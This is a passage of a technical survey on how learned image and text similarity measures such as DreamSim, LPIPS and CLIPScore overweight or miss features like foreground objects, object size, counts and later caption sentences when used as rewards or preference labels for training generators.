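# Biases of learned image and text similarity measures used as preference labels or rewards

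## What are learned similarity measures, and how do they become preferences or rewards?

A learned similarity measure uses a neural network to score the similarity of two images, two texts, or an image and a text. Researchers first built such measures to evaluate image generators, captioning systems and machine translation. Developers now also use them in training, either to label one of two outputs as preferred or as a reward that the model learns to increase. Every measure is more sensitive to some features than to others, and a model trained on its scores can pick up the same emphasis.

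Suppose someone wants a particular image, the target, and a generator produces two candidates. A program can compare each candidate with the target and record the closer one as preferred, without anyone looking at the images. *FABRIC* (2023), a paper on adapting image generators to a user's taste, simulated its users this way. In each batch, it labeled the image most similar to the target as liked and the least similar as disliked. It measured similarity with CLIP, a widely used model that represents images and texts in a common form.

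Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, compared this shortcut with real choices. Their system shows a user four images, the user marks whichever come closest to a target, and the system uses the answer to propose four more, for fifty rounds. The researchers then replaced the user with a similarity score. The final images had a CLIP similarity to the target of 0.936 when a person chose and 0.925 when CLIP replaced the person. On LPIPS, a distance for which lower is better, they scored 0.550 when a person chose and 0.592 when LPIPS steered the search. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people catch nuances that the measures don't capture. That may be right, but if the only difference were in which images were judged closest to the target, the search steered by CLIP should still have scored higher on CLIP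 similarity. Some of the gap must come from how well the search worked with each kind of feedback.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most of these measures start from an embedding, the list of numbers (a vector) by which a neural network represents an image or a text. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has an identifiable meaning. Training adjusts the network so that inputs that belong together get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

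Suppose the target image has the embedding (2, 1, 2), candidate A has (2, 2, 1) and candidate B has (4, 0, 3). The dot product with the target is 8 for A and 14 for B. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a cosine similarity of 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89, for A and 14/(3 × 5), or about 0.93, for B. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule for turning these similarities into a preference, which is that the distance is 1 minus the cosine and the image with the smaller distance wins. B wins, with a distance of about 0.07 against 0.11 for A.

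Using a different formula on the same three lists gives the opposite label. The straight-line distance to the target is 1.41 for A and 2.45 for B, so A would win. Straight-line distance takes into account the length of an embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. The label therefore depends on both the network, which determines what the numbers represent, and the formula used to compare them.

### How the main measures compute a score

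LPIPS and DreamSim are perceptual metrics, meaning that their scores are intended to match what people see as similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS and found that the internal activations of networks trained for other tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, track human judgements of similarity far better than pixel-based formulas do. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the computation for one common network, VGG16. Both images pass through the network, and their activations are read at five layers. At each layer, LPIPS scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images, and averages it over the picture. It then adds up the five results. The weights are learned from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in which a person saw a small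 image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the closer version.

DreamSim scores a pair of whole images by the cosine distance between their embeddings. Fu and colleagues build each embedding by concatenating those from CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learned from images without captions. They then tune 0.67% of each network's parameters on people's choices of which of two synthetic images is more similar to a reference. The tuning pushes the chosen image closer to the reference than the other image by a set margin.

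*CLIPScore* (2021) rates how well a caption matches an image, without needing a human-written caption for comparison. It uses CLIP, which consists of one network for images and one for texts, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as the cosine between the two embeddings, set to zero if negative and multiplied by 2.5. A cosine of 0.3 thus becomes a score of 0.75. The multiplication stretches the scale but doesn't change which of two captions scores higher. Some papers use the term differently. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), the CLIP score is a plain cosine averaged over two versions of CLIP, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

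For texts, the simplest learned measure condenses each sentence into one embedding and takes the cosine between the two embeddings. The result depends on the choice of network and on how the program pools the words into one embedding, as the survey *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) points out. BERTScore instead gives every token (a word or piece of a word) its own embedding, which reflects the surrounding sentence, and finds the token's best match in the other text. If the two tokens of a candidate text have best matches of 0.9 and 0.7 in the reference text, precision is their average, 0.8. If the three tokens of the reference have best matches of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the candidate, recall is their average, 0.7. The usual final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.75. The third token's weak match lowers recall, which is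 how BERTScore registers an omission.

BLEURT and COMET predict a score directly instead of measuring an angle. BLEURT feeds the reference and the candidate together into a language model, and a final layer outputs one number. It was trained to predict the ratings people had given to translations. COMET works similarly but also takes the sentence in the original language as input. Tavakolian and colleagues warn that such learned evaluators can become unreliable on material unlike their training data.

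Preference scores such as PickScore and HPS predict which image people would choose, not how closely an image resembles a target. Developers made many of them by tuning CLIP on pairs of images generated from the same prompt, so that the image people had chosen scored higher against that prompt. These models still compare an image embedding with a text embedding, but a high score now means that people are likely to prefer the image. Whatever CLIP failed to represent before the tuning may still be missing afterwards. People's choices also depend on the instructions they receive. Under the guideline reproduced in *HPSv3* (2025), annotators are to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge by the match between text and image alone.

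### Three routes from a score into training

A score can be turned into a preference label. The standard method for learning from such labels is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Diffusion image generators work by removing noise from an image step by step, and for them the error in removing noise stands in for likelihood. The model is trained to improve on the frozen copy by more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. A setting called β controls how closely the model stays to the copy, and *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) notes that a large β dampens preference learning. In its basic form, DPO uses only which output won, so it treats a near tie the same as a clear win.

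The labels may come from people. For the image generator in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images made from one prompt. Miao, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did without them. Their task was to place a particular subject, say someone's dog, in new scenes. For each subject the base model produced 32 images from eight prompts such as one that puts the dog on the Moon. ALIGN, a model of the same type as CLIP, then scored these images and the original photographs against the prompt. The researchers turned the two scores of each pair into a label with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between the scores:

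P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

When two scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of getting the label. Miao and colleagues rescaled their scores to between 0 and 1, so even the widest possible gap would give the higher scorer the label only 73% of the time. The labels therefore reflect a good deal of chance as well as ALIGN's preferences. The scores used for the labels measure only the match with the text. The reward function can also include resemblance to the photographs, but the researchers set the weight on resemblance to zero for the training labels and taught it through a separate part of the training objective.

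The score can also act directly as a reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a framework for agents that learn to maximize a single number from experience. For a generator, experience means producing outputs and receiving their scores. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) uses DreamSim this way. A model writes drawing code, a program renders the code as an image, and the similarity of that image to the target is part of the reward. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) describes one common training procedure, GRPO, in which the model produces a group of outputs for the same input. GRPO scores each output, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. Training then makes outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely,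 with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A bonus that the measure gives equally to every output in the group cancels out, so the model learns only from differences between the outputs.

When the reward has to come from human choices, developers first train a reward model on comparisons. *OneReward* (2025) describes this step with the same Bradley–Terry formula, used in reverse to find scores that make the known choices probable. DPO skips the separate reward model, which is much of its appeal.

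The third route is to select outputs by their scores. In best-of-n selection, a program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, but the selected outputs still reflect whatever the score overvalues. Developers can then train the model on those outputs. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) uses PickScore and HPSv2 to choose the examples its model imitates, because human labels were sparse.

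Kaduri and colleagues compared some of these options from the same starting model, which turns pictures of scientific diagrams into code. They trained on a similarity score called SelfSim and checked the results with DreamSim. The starting model scored 80.3 out of 100. Repeated fine-tuning on its own best-scoring samples raised this to 81.5, reinforcement learning on the finished drawing raised it to 83.9, and their own method, which also rewards progress partway through the drawing, raised it to 86.9. In a parallel experiment with another drawing format and a pixel-based reward, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as they took more samples from each and kept the best. They infer that training mainly increases how often the model produces good outputs that it could already produce occasionally.

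Researchers also use similarity as a proxy for preference when they evaluate the finished model. *PrefGen* (2025) reports CLIP similarity to images that a user liked as one measure of alignment with that user's preferences, alongside human evaluation. The work on implicit user feedback never computes win rates with the score that picked the training examples, but this precaution helps less if the two scores are closely related, as PickScore and HPSv2 are. *What Comes Next?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.98 between DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity across 32 systems that illustrate the next page of a story (negative because one is a distance). Such agreement could come from real differences in quality between the systems, but it could also come from shared blind spots, which are plausible because DreamSim contains a CLIP embedding.

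### When a weighting counts as a bias

A similarity measure has to give some features more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer is the square if the measure gives more weight to colour and the blue circle if it gives more weight to shape, and which answer is right depends on what the comparison is for. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) accounts for this by having people compare images on a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background.

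A bias of a measure is a systematic response to an attribute that the intended judgement should ignore or weigh differently. For example, a score that responds to the main subject but not the background is suitable for checking whether a generated dog is still the customer's dog, but biased for checking whether an image reproduces a room. Random error tends to average out over many labels, whereas bias pushes them all in one direction.

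A learned measure shares some biases with the people whose judgement it imitates. If annotators reward artistry, a score fitted to their choices will tend to place an attractive image above a plainer one that follows the prompt more closely. That ranking correctly predicts preference but is biased as a check on faithfulness to the prompt. Other biases belong to the measure alone. Blur is the standard example, though it involves pixel distance, an older measure that isn't learned. Zhang and colleagues note that blurring changes an image greatly to the eye but very little in pixel distance, so a pixel-based score rates a blurred copy highly.

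Checking a measure against human choices can reveal only biases that people don't share, because the measure and the raters agree on the shared ones. DreamSim matched people's choices in 96% of cases on the dataset that Fu and colleagues collected, which is strong evidence against large biases of its own on such images. However, the dataset includes only comparisons where at least six people voted and all agreed. To find a shared bias, a developer needs a standard other than people's overall choice, such as a separate question about the background or a count of the objects the prompt asked for.

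## Which parts of an image do perceptual metrics weigh most?

Several research groups have found that DreamSim responds more to the main object in an image than to the background. Older perceptual metrics respond mostly to how much of the image has changed, wherever the change is. DreamSim's emphasis on the main object comes partly from the networks inside it and probably also from the images and human choices used to train it.

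### How DreamSim learned from people's choices

Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim on their NIGHTS dataset, whose images they generated with Stable Diffusion. Every prompt was "An image of a" followed by a single category, such as a flower, a dish or a kind of place. Each triplet of a reference and two candidates came from one prompt, so its images show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, colour, viewpoint or layout. The researchers left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because Stable Diffusion tended to deform people. Human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the dataset.

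The instructions to the paid online raters did not define similarity, and raters spent about three seconds on each triplet. Some triplets were checks in which one candidate was identical to the reference. The researchers discarded all answers from the raters who failed at least one check, about a fifth of the total.

Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that people make instinctively and share with one another. They started with 100,000 triplets and collected votes in ten rounds, dropping a triplet once raters disagreed about it. The second round removed almost 19,000. The 20,019 triplets that remained at the end, about a fifth of the total, each had at least six unanimous votes.

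The margin in DreamSim's tuning comes from a triplet loss, a number that training reduces:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected image − distance to chosen image))

If the chosen image is at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.40, the gap of 0.10 exceeds the margin of 0.05, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on the network. If the rejected image is at 0.32 instead, the gap is only 0.02 and the loss is 0.03, so training reduces the chosen image's distance and increases the rejected one's. If the chosen image is at 0.32 and the rejected one at 0.30, the order is wrong and the loss rises to 0.07. The formula doesn't distinguish foreground from background, so training strengthens whichever features separate the chosen images from the rejected ones in this dataset.

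Before this tuning, the combination of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO agreed with people on 90.8% of the test triplets. The tuning raised this to 96.2%, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS and 50% for random guessing.

### Tests on the foreground and the background

To find out which parts of an image affect DreamSim's rankings, Fu and colleagues altered the triplets and counted how often it still ranked the same candidate first. In one test, they used a program to separate the main object from the background, then replaced one of the two with random noise. This kept the object's outline but removed the colour, shading and texture of the replaced region. Noise in the foreground changed the top-ranked candidate more often than noise in the background. Flipping the reference image changed it least often, while removing colour or shading had larger effects.

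This test compares DreamSim only with itself, and Fu and colleagues caution that people may be more sensitive to other attributes. The images also limit what the result can show. Most of the detail that distinguishes one picture of a flower from another may be in the flower, in which case almost any measure would lose more information when noise covers the foreground than when it covers the background.

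In a second analysis, Fu and colleagues drew 10,000 random triplets of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for every region. The labels distinguish countable objects, such as horses and chairs, from materials and surroundings, such as sky, grass and road. The researchers calculated how much of each photograph each category covers, then checked how often DreamSim ranked the candidate with the more similar coverage closer to the reference. On NIGHTS, which has no such labels, they did the same with the colours of the foreground and the background. The table gives the percentage of agreement, where 50% is chance. DISTS is another learned metric that, like LPIPS, compares the internal activations of a network.

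| Measure | Countable objects (COCO) | Sky, road and similar (COCO) | Foreground colour (NIGHTS) | Background colour (NIGHTS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 58.7 | 59.5 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| DINO, untuned | 58.3 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| OpenCLIP, untuned | 55.1 | 57.9 | 69.3 | 64.7 |
| DISTS | 55.3 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LPIPS | 53.8 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 62.0 |

In the COCO analysis, DreamSim follows countable objects more closely than LPIPS and DISTS do, and sky and road less closely. It agreed slightly more often with the presence of people, at 55.3% against 53.8% for LPIPS and 51.8% for DISTS. However, DreamSim's figure for sky and road is a little higher than its figure for objects, so the analysis supports only the claim that it weighs objects more heavily than the older metrics do. All the figures are fairly close to chance, so the area each category covers explains little of any measure's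 ranking.

On NIGHTS, the colour of the foreground agrees with DreamSim's choice 6.3 percentage points more often than the colour of the background does. But DISTS also has a 2.3-point gap in the same direction, which suggests that the images themselves account for part of DreamSim's gap.

Better evidence comes from research on novel view synthesis, which renders a scene from a viewpoint where no camera stood. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) used a program to separate the foreground and background of about 500 photographs, checked the results by hand, and damaged each region on its own. They applied ten kinds of damage that resemble rendering faults, such as blur, colour shifts and floating blobs. They scored the damaged images with DreamSim, LPIPS and two older formulas: PSNR, which measures the error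 in individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares structure and contrast in small areas.

DreamSim's similarity score fell as the damaged area grew, and fell further when the damage was in the foreground. The other three scores depended mostly on the size of the damaged area and differed little between foreground and background damage. Wickrema and colleagues plotted the scores against the size of the damage, so the larger drop isn't just because foreground objects fill more of the picture. Their test also used real photographs and milder damage than complete replacement with noise.

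One benchmark, presented in *Unconstrained Large-scale 3D Reconstruction and Rendering across Altitudes* (Joshi, Carney and colleagues, 2025), has already adapted to this weighting. It tests programs that build 3D models of real sites from ground-level, security and airborne cameras, and scores each model by the average DreamSim distance between its rendered views and real photographs. Joshi and colleagues chose DreamSim because the low-level metrics reacted severely to changes in appearance that people often cannot see. They also noticed a few clear cases of DreamSim's low sensitivity to background details, so they selected reference photographs with obvious foreground objects. This should make the scores more reliable for those photographs, but errors in parts of a site without a prominent object may still have little effect on the scores.

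### When the background still determines the ranking

A metric that weighs the foreground more heavily can still rate an image of a different object as closer than another image of the same object. For *Are These the Same Apple?*, Kotar, Tian and colleagues (2023) photographed pairs of similar objects, such as two apples, with each object in four everyday settings. Given one photograph, a measure had to find another of the same object among the remaining seven, three of which were correct. DreamSim's top match was correct only 11.8% of the time, compared with about 43% for random guessing.

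A result so far below chance means that the metric consistently favoured the wrong object. Kotar and colleagues attribute CLIP's similarly poor result to the setting, since CLIP scored a different object in the same place as closer than the same object somewhere else. When a program removed the backgrounds, DreamSim's success rate rose to 47.0%, still only slightly better than guessing.

A measure that gives more weight to the foreground can still prefer an image with the wrong object and a matching background. For example, a hypothetical measure might give the foreground 70% of the weight and the background 30%, although DreamSim has no such explicit split. If the same apple in a new place differs from the reference by 0.05 in the foreground and 0.60 in the background, its total difference is 0.215. If a different apple in the original place differs by 0.15 in the foreground and not at all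 in the background, its total is only 0.105. The measure therefore rates the different apple as more similar to the reference, because the two candidates differ much more in the background than in the foreground. The ranking depends on each region's weight multiplied by how much that region differs between the candidates.

Fu and colleagues saw a related failure when they used DreamSim to search for photographs that matched sketches. It sometimes returned photographs with white or grey backgrounds, which resembled the sketch's paper more than its subject.

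### Where the weighting may come from

The networks had part of this weighting before Fu and colleagues tuned them. On NIGHTS, foreground colour led background colour by 3.8 points for untuned DINO, 4.6 for untuned OpenCLIP and 6.3 for DreamSim. On COCO, DINO followed countable objects almost as closely as DreamSim did. The comparison does not include the untuned combination of networks, so some of DreamSim's larger gap could come from combining the networks rather than tuning them.

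Attention maps, which estimate which regions of an image contributed most to a network's output, give more direct evidence about the tuning. Fu and colleagues compared maps from the same networks before and after training on NIGHTS. After training, the maps covered more of the main object, such as the whole body of a fish, and gave less weight to scattered patches of background. The maps show individual examples, so they indicate the direction of the change but not its size.

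An earlier metric with a very different training set also emphasised certain objects. Chinen, Ballé and colleagues at Google built it from VGG-16, a network trained to name objects in photographs, and described it in *Towards a Semantic Perceptual Image Metric* (2018). They fitted only ten weights to 700,000 human judgements of distorted image patches. The patches came from random positions, so probably few contained faces, yet the metric responded strongly to damage in faces and text. It responded much less when the researchers scrambled a face's pixels before adding the same noise, so it was reacting to the face as an object and not just to its colours or brightness.

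Both the network and the people contributed to this. Fitting the ten weights to human choices made the responses much more specific than setting all the weights to the same value did. The researchers deliberately gave raters few instructions, and one volunteer, asked to explain her ratings of a house above the sea, said "you're taking a picture of the house, not the sky". But the metric did not reliably favour the main subject. In some of its errors, it was too sensitive to small background objects and discounted large ones in the foreground. Chinen and colleagues suspect that scale causes this. VGG-16 was trained on small images, and in one example the metric responded strongly to a face only after they shrank the picture until the face was about 90 pixels high.

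The prompts used to generate the NIGHTS images probably strengthened DreamSim's emphasis on the foreground. A prompt that names one category usually produces a picture with one subject, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset focuses heavily on objects. Differences in the subject are likely to explain many of the choices people make about such pictures, and the triplet loss strengthens the features that predict those choices. This is an inference from how the images were made. Fu and colleagues do not report tuning the same networks on scenes without a main subject, which would be needed to test it.

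The unanimity filter could also have removed many triplets in which one candidate has the right subject and the other has the right background, because raters would probably split on them. Many of the remaining triplets may be ones where subject and background favour the same candidate, or where one difference is too large for anyone to overlook. Such data would contain little information about how people trade the two off, so DreamSim could keep whatever balance its networks started with. This problem would not show up in the 96.2% agreement, because the filter would have removed the same conflicts from the test set. This too is an inference, since the published results do not include a version trained on the discarded triplets.

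### Is foreground weighting a bias?

Wickrema and colleagues call the weighting an algorithmic bias, but argue that human vision shares it and that it therefore brings DreamSim closer to human judgement. They support this with earlier research on how people search scenes, and did not test people on the damaged photographs used in their study.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) gives the argument some support. People judged whether generated scenes were the same as the originals, and a low DreamSim distance predicted the answer "same", while PSNR did not. This is good evidence that DreamSim captures much of what people notice in a scene, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of the foreground.

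In *Objectness Similarity* (2025), Uchida, Togo and colleagues asked 23 people from their laboratory to rate 3D reconstructions. They compared the ratings with several metrics, computed once on whole images and once only on the patches that contain objects. Restricting the metrics to objects raised their rank correlation with the ratings from 0.647 to 0.702 for LPIPS and from 0.483 to 0.551 for SSIM, but lowered it from 0.658 to 0.579 for PSNR and from 0.774 to 0.756 for similarity between CLIP embeddings. The gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had told raters to consider whether each object was recognizable and to ignore the background when judging this.

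People seem to favour main subjects when nobody specifies what to compare. If DreamSim is meant to approximate that overall impression, it should give the foreground some extra weight. None of these studies measured whether it weights the foreground more or less than people do. A study could test this by giving people and DreamSim the same triplets, in which one candidate has the more similar subject and the other has the more similar background.

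Resembling human vision does not justify a metric's weighting when the task determines which parts of an image should count. *Setting the Stage* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies story illustration, where a generator must keep a given location while adding a person or object and perhaps changing the viewpoint. A new figure in the foreground increases the DreamSim distance, even though the user requested it. The researchers asked people which outputs best preserved the location. Where people had a clear preference, DreamSim agreed with them 90.85% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to ignore added objects, blur, zoom and moderate changes of viewpoint, agreed 95.63% of the time.

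DreamSim was still right in most cases, but it made about twice as many errors. Some of the extra errors may not come from the foreground, since zooming and background blur also increased its distances. The comparison may also have been fairly easy, because one of the four generators received under 2% of the votes for preserving the location, and almost any measure could rank its images last. DreamSim's disadvantage could be larger among generators of similar quality.

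The human raters in this study could disregard the foreground because they were asked about the location. DreamSim gives a pair of images the same score whatever the question is. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* shows that this lowers agreement with people when they compare images by a named aspect. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three images, two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average, while DreamSim agreed with a person 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, with chance at 33.3%. Some metrics try to address this problem by accepting a description of what to compare.

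Extra weight on the foreground is a bias when judging the site models that Joshi and colleagues evaluate, because a first responder may need an accurate doorway or road at the edge of the view, even if a casual viewer would look at the car in front. When the task is to recognize an individual object, as in the test with the apples, the background should not count at all, but DreamSim still gives it too much weight.

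## What do scores that compare an image with a text overvalue or miss?

Scores such as CLIPScore depend strongly on whether an image shows the objects named in the text, especially when those objects are large and central. They depend much less on the number of objects, which colour belongs to which object, and the later sentences of a long description. They also tend to be higher for a typical-looking image than for an unusual one, even when only the unusual one fits the text. Much of this probably comes from how CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

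### What matching captions teaches a model

In training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and has to give each image a higher cosine similarity to its own caption than to the others. This is called contrastive training. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, give the loss, which for one image is:

loss = −log [ exp(similarity to own caption / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all captions ]

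The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its caption, "three dogs on a beach". If the only other caption is "a red bus", with a similarity of 0.20, the fraction is 0.99995 and the loss is almost zero. The model can reach this result by recognizing dogs, without counting them. If the other caption is "two dogs on a beach", with a similarity of 0.295, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, so training pushes the model to represent the number of dogs. Real batches are much larger, but they probably rarely include two captions that differ only in a number.

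The captions add to the problem. Lavoie and colleagues point out that most are short and describe the salient objects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, argue that few state quantities. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) also attributes the problem to CLIP's use of separate image and text networks. The image network must condense the whole image into one embedding without access to the text, and it mostly encodes the salient object and its surroundings. In photographs dominated by a plane or a bus, CLIP's response to the word "person" fell on seemingly random spots instead of the person.

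This gets worse when an image contains many objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the image's embedding was about as far from those labels as that of random noise.

### Object size and position

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) was an early test of whether scores depend on the size of the object a caption mentions. It used 24,610 COCO photographs, each with one true caption about a small object and one about a large object, such as "There is a knife" and "There is a pizza". With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, CLIPScore averaged 0.396 for the small objects and 0.434 for the large ones. Scrambled captions about large objects, such as "A there pizza is", averaged 0.436,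 which was also higher than the average for grammatical captions about small ones. UMIC, a metric trained to tell human-written captions from similar wrong ones, scored small objects higher, averaging 0.317 for them and 0.232 for large ones.

Ahmadi and Agrawal did not control for salience, so some of the gap may reflect which object was the main subject. Large and small objects also tend to be different kinds of object, and CLIP may respond more to "pizza" than to "knife" regardless of size.

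Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, had CLIP choose between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". When the subject was in the picture, its relative size correlated with the margin by which CLIP favoured the right caption (r = 0.32, or about 10% of the variation). After the researchers excluded images whose subject was below a minimum size, which removed 43% of them, CLIP chose correctly 85% of the time. The researchers measured size with CLIPSeg, a program built on CLIP. If CLIP has trouble recognizing a subject, CLIPSeg may also underestimate its size, which would inflate the correlation.

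Object size still affected scores in tests from 2026. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) scored photographs with one dominant object using CLIPScore, UMIC, two other caption metrics and a language model acting as judge. All five gave their highest scores when the object covered 50–70% of the picture, and lower ones when it was very small or nearly filled the frame. UMIC no longer looks like an exception, although this test compared different photographs, not two objects in the same one.

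The scores also depend on where an object is in the image. When Agarwal and colleagues moved an object from the top left to the bottom right of the same background, the scores rose by about 7–9%. People who compared a sample of the altered images with the originals nearly always considered both versions equally good.

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of object size and position separately by pasting small pictures of objects onto textured backgrounds. Two versions of OpenCLIP recognized larger objects more accurately, but did worse when objects were away from the centre, even at the same size. In another test, models saw real photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair, and had to choose the caption that named both. SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, was right 97.1% of the time when the pot or similar object was near the centre and 69.6%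 when it was not. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 33.5% for the largest EVA-02 model, but by only 17.5 points for OpenAI's older large CLIP model, so newer models are not reliably better.

In the CLIP models that Chew and colleagues examined, the parts of the network that represent individual image patches still responded to the off-centre objects. The information disappeared when the network combined the patches into one embedding. Drawing red boxes around the objects raised the off-centre accuracy of the largest EVA-02 model to 73.5%, but lowered a small OpenAI model's accuracy by 10 points.

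Another remedy is to give each object in an image its own embedding and score the text against the object that matches it best. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ObjEmbed*, report that this beat models with a single embedding per image by around 20 points on benchmarks where the query describes only one part of an image. Some of the gain may come from training on descriptions of individual objects.

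Replacing the score with a general vision-language model doesn't remove the problem. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) tested 15 such models on 18,204 questions about small objects and found them weak. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) explains that these models divide an image into a limited number of visual tokens, so a small object may get too few. In one example, GPT-5.4 found all the symbols on a sheet when each spanned 2.86 tokens per side, but only 75% when each spanned 1.40.

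### Counts, colours and relations

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared human-written captions with copies in which one detail was wrong. A common version of CLIP scored the true caption higher 95.5% of the time when the wrong detail was an object, 82.7% when it was a colour and 66.5% when it was a number. The average gap in similarity between the true and altered captions was 0.037 for objects but only 0.004 for numbers. A basic SigLIP model performed at about chance on all three, although it classifies images well. The paper suggests that this is because SigLIP's training scores each image–caption pair separately instead of ranking captions against one another.

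CLIPScore also rewards a caption for naming more of the visible objects. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests, it averaged 0.449 for true captions that named one object, 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. Rewarding completeness is reasonable, but CLIPScore can also reward nonsense that names more of the objects. For one photograph, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the correct caption, "The color of the grass is brown", scored 0.405. On pairs of captions that differed only in a detail, CLIPScore failed to rank the right one higher in 46% of cases, whereas people chose wrongly in 15%.

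Scores that compare an image with a text are less reliable for relations than for objects. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) tested CLIP with a sentence and two images, one of which differed from the sentence in a single element. CLIP picked the right image 89% of the time when the object of the sentence differed and 81% when the verb did. More concrete words raised the scores of both images, but raised the wrong image's score more.

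CLIPScore can also miss a swap of colours between two subjects, because the picture still contains everything the prompt mentions, as *WeGenBench* (2026) illustrates. To find the source of such errors, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify each object's attributes from an image or text embedding alone. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on image embeddings with two objects and about 60% with many, and they stayed above 80% on text embeddings. Each embedding therefore contains much of the information about which attributes belong to which object, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings uses it poorly.

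CLIP models seem to lose the number of objects when they embed an image, before they compare it with the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave nine CLIP models pictures with different numbers of circles, and the embeddings were very close together whatever the number. A better formula for comparing embeddings could help with swapped colours but cannot recover a count that the image embedding barely contains.

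### The later sentences of a long caption

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, about three or four sentences. Long-CLIP raises this limit to 248 through further training on detailed captions. Lavoie and colleagues tested whether Long-CLIP uses the extra text by having it find the right image for each caption in DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long captions. Swapping a caption's first and fourth sentences reduced the share of correct first results by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the first sentence reduced it by 17.1. The swap is cleaner evidence of bias because it keeps all the caption's information, while removing a sentence deletes some.

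Padding has a similar effect. Putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of a caption made retrieval worse for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, especially for the two SigLIP models. Long-CLIP also gave images a higher average similarity to the caption's opening sentence alone (0.320) than to the full, correct caption (0.308), so a developer who used it as a score would tend to favour a one-line summary over an accurate, detailed description.

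Lavoie and colleagues trace this to the training captions, which typically open with a summary. The summary is often enough to tell an image from the others in the batch, so the model gains little by using the rest of the caption. Long-CLIP trains on the full caption and separately on its first sentence. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites earlier research on text embeddings in which a bias towards the beginning also appeared only after contrastive training.

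The proposed fix, DeBias-CLIP, keeps the full caption but changes the short one. It drops the opening summary, picks a random number of the remaining sentences in random order, and moves some of the empty padding tokens to the front so the text occupies later positions. The model needs no extra parameters. For OpenAI's CLIP, the loss from swapping sentences fell from 9.7 to 3.5 points. It was still 6.1 points for SigLIP and 6.5 for SigLIP2.

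Most of the improvement comes from dropping the summary. With equally long training, this raised the share of correct first results on DOCCI from 75.2% to 80.9%. Adding random selection and padding lowered it to 79.7% but improved retrieval with short captions.

### When a typical image beats a correct one

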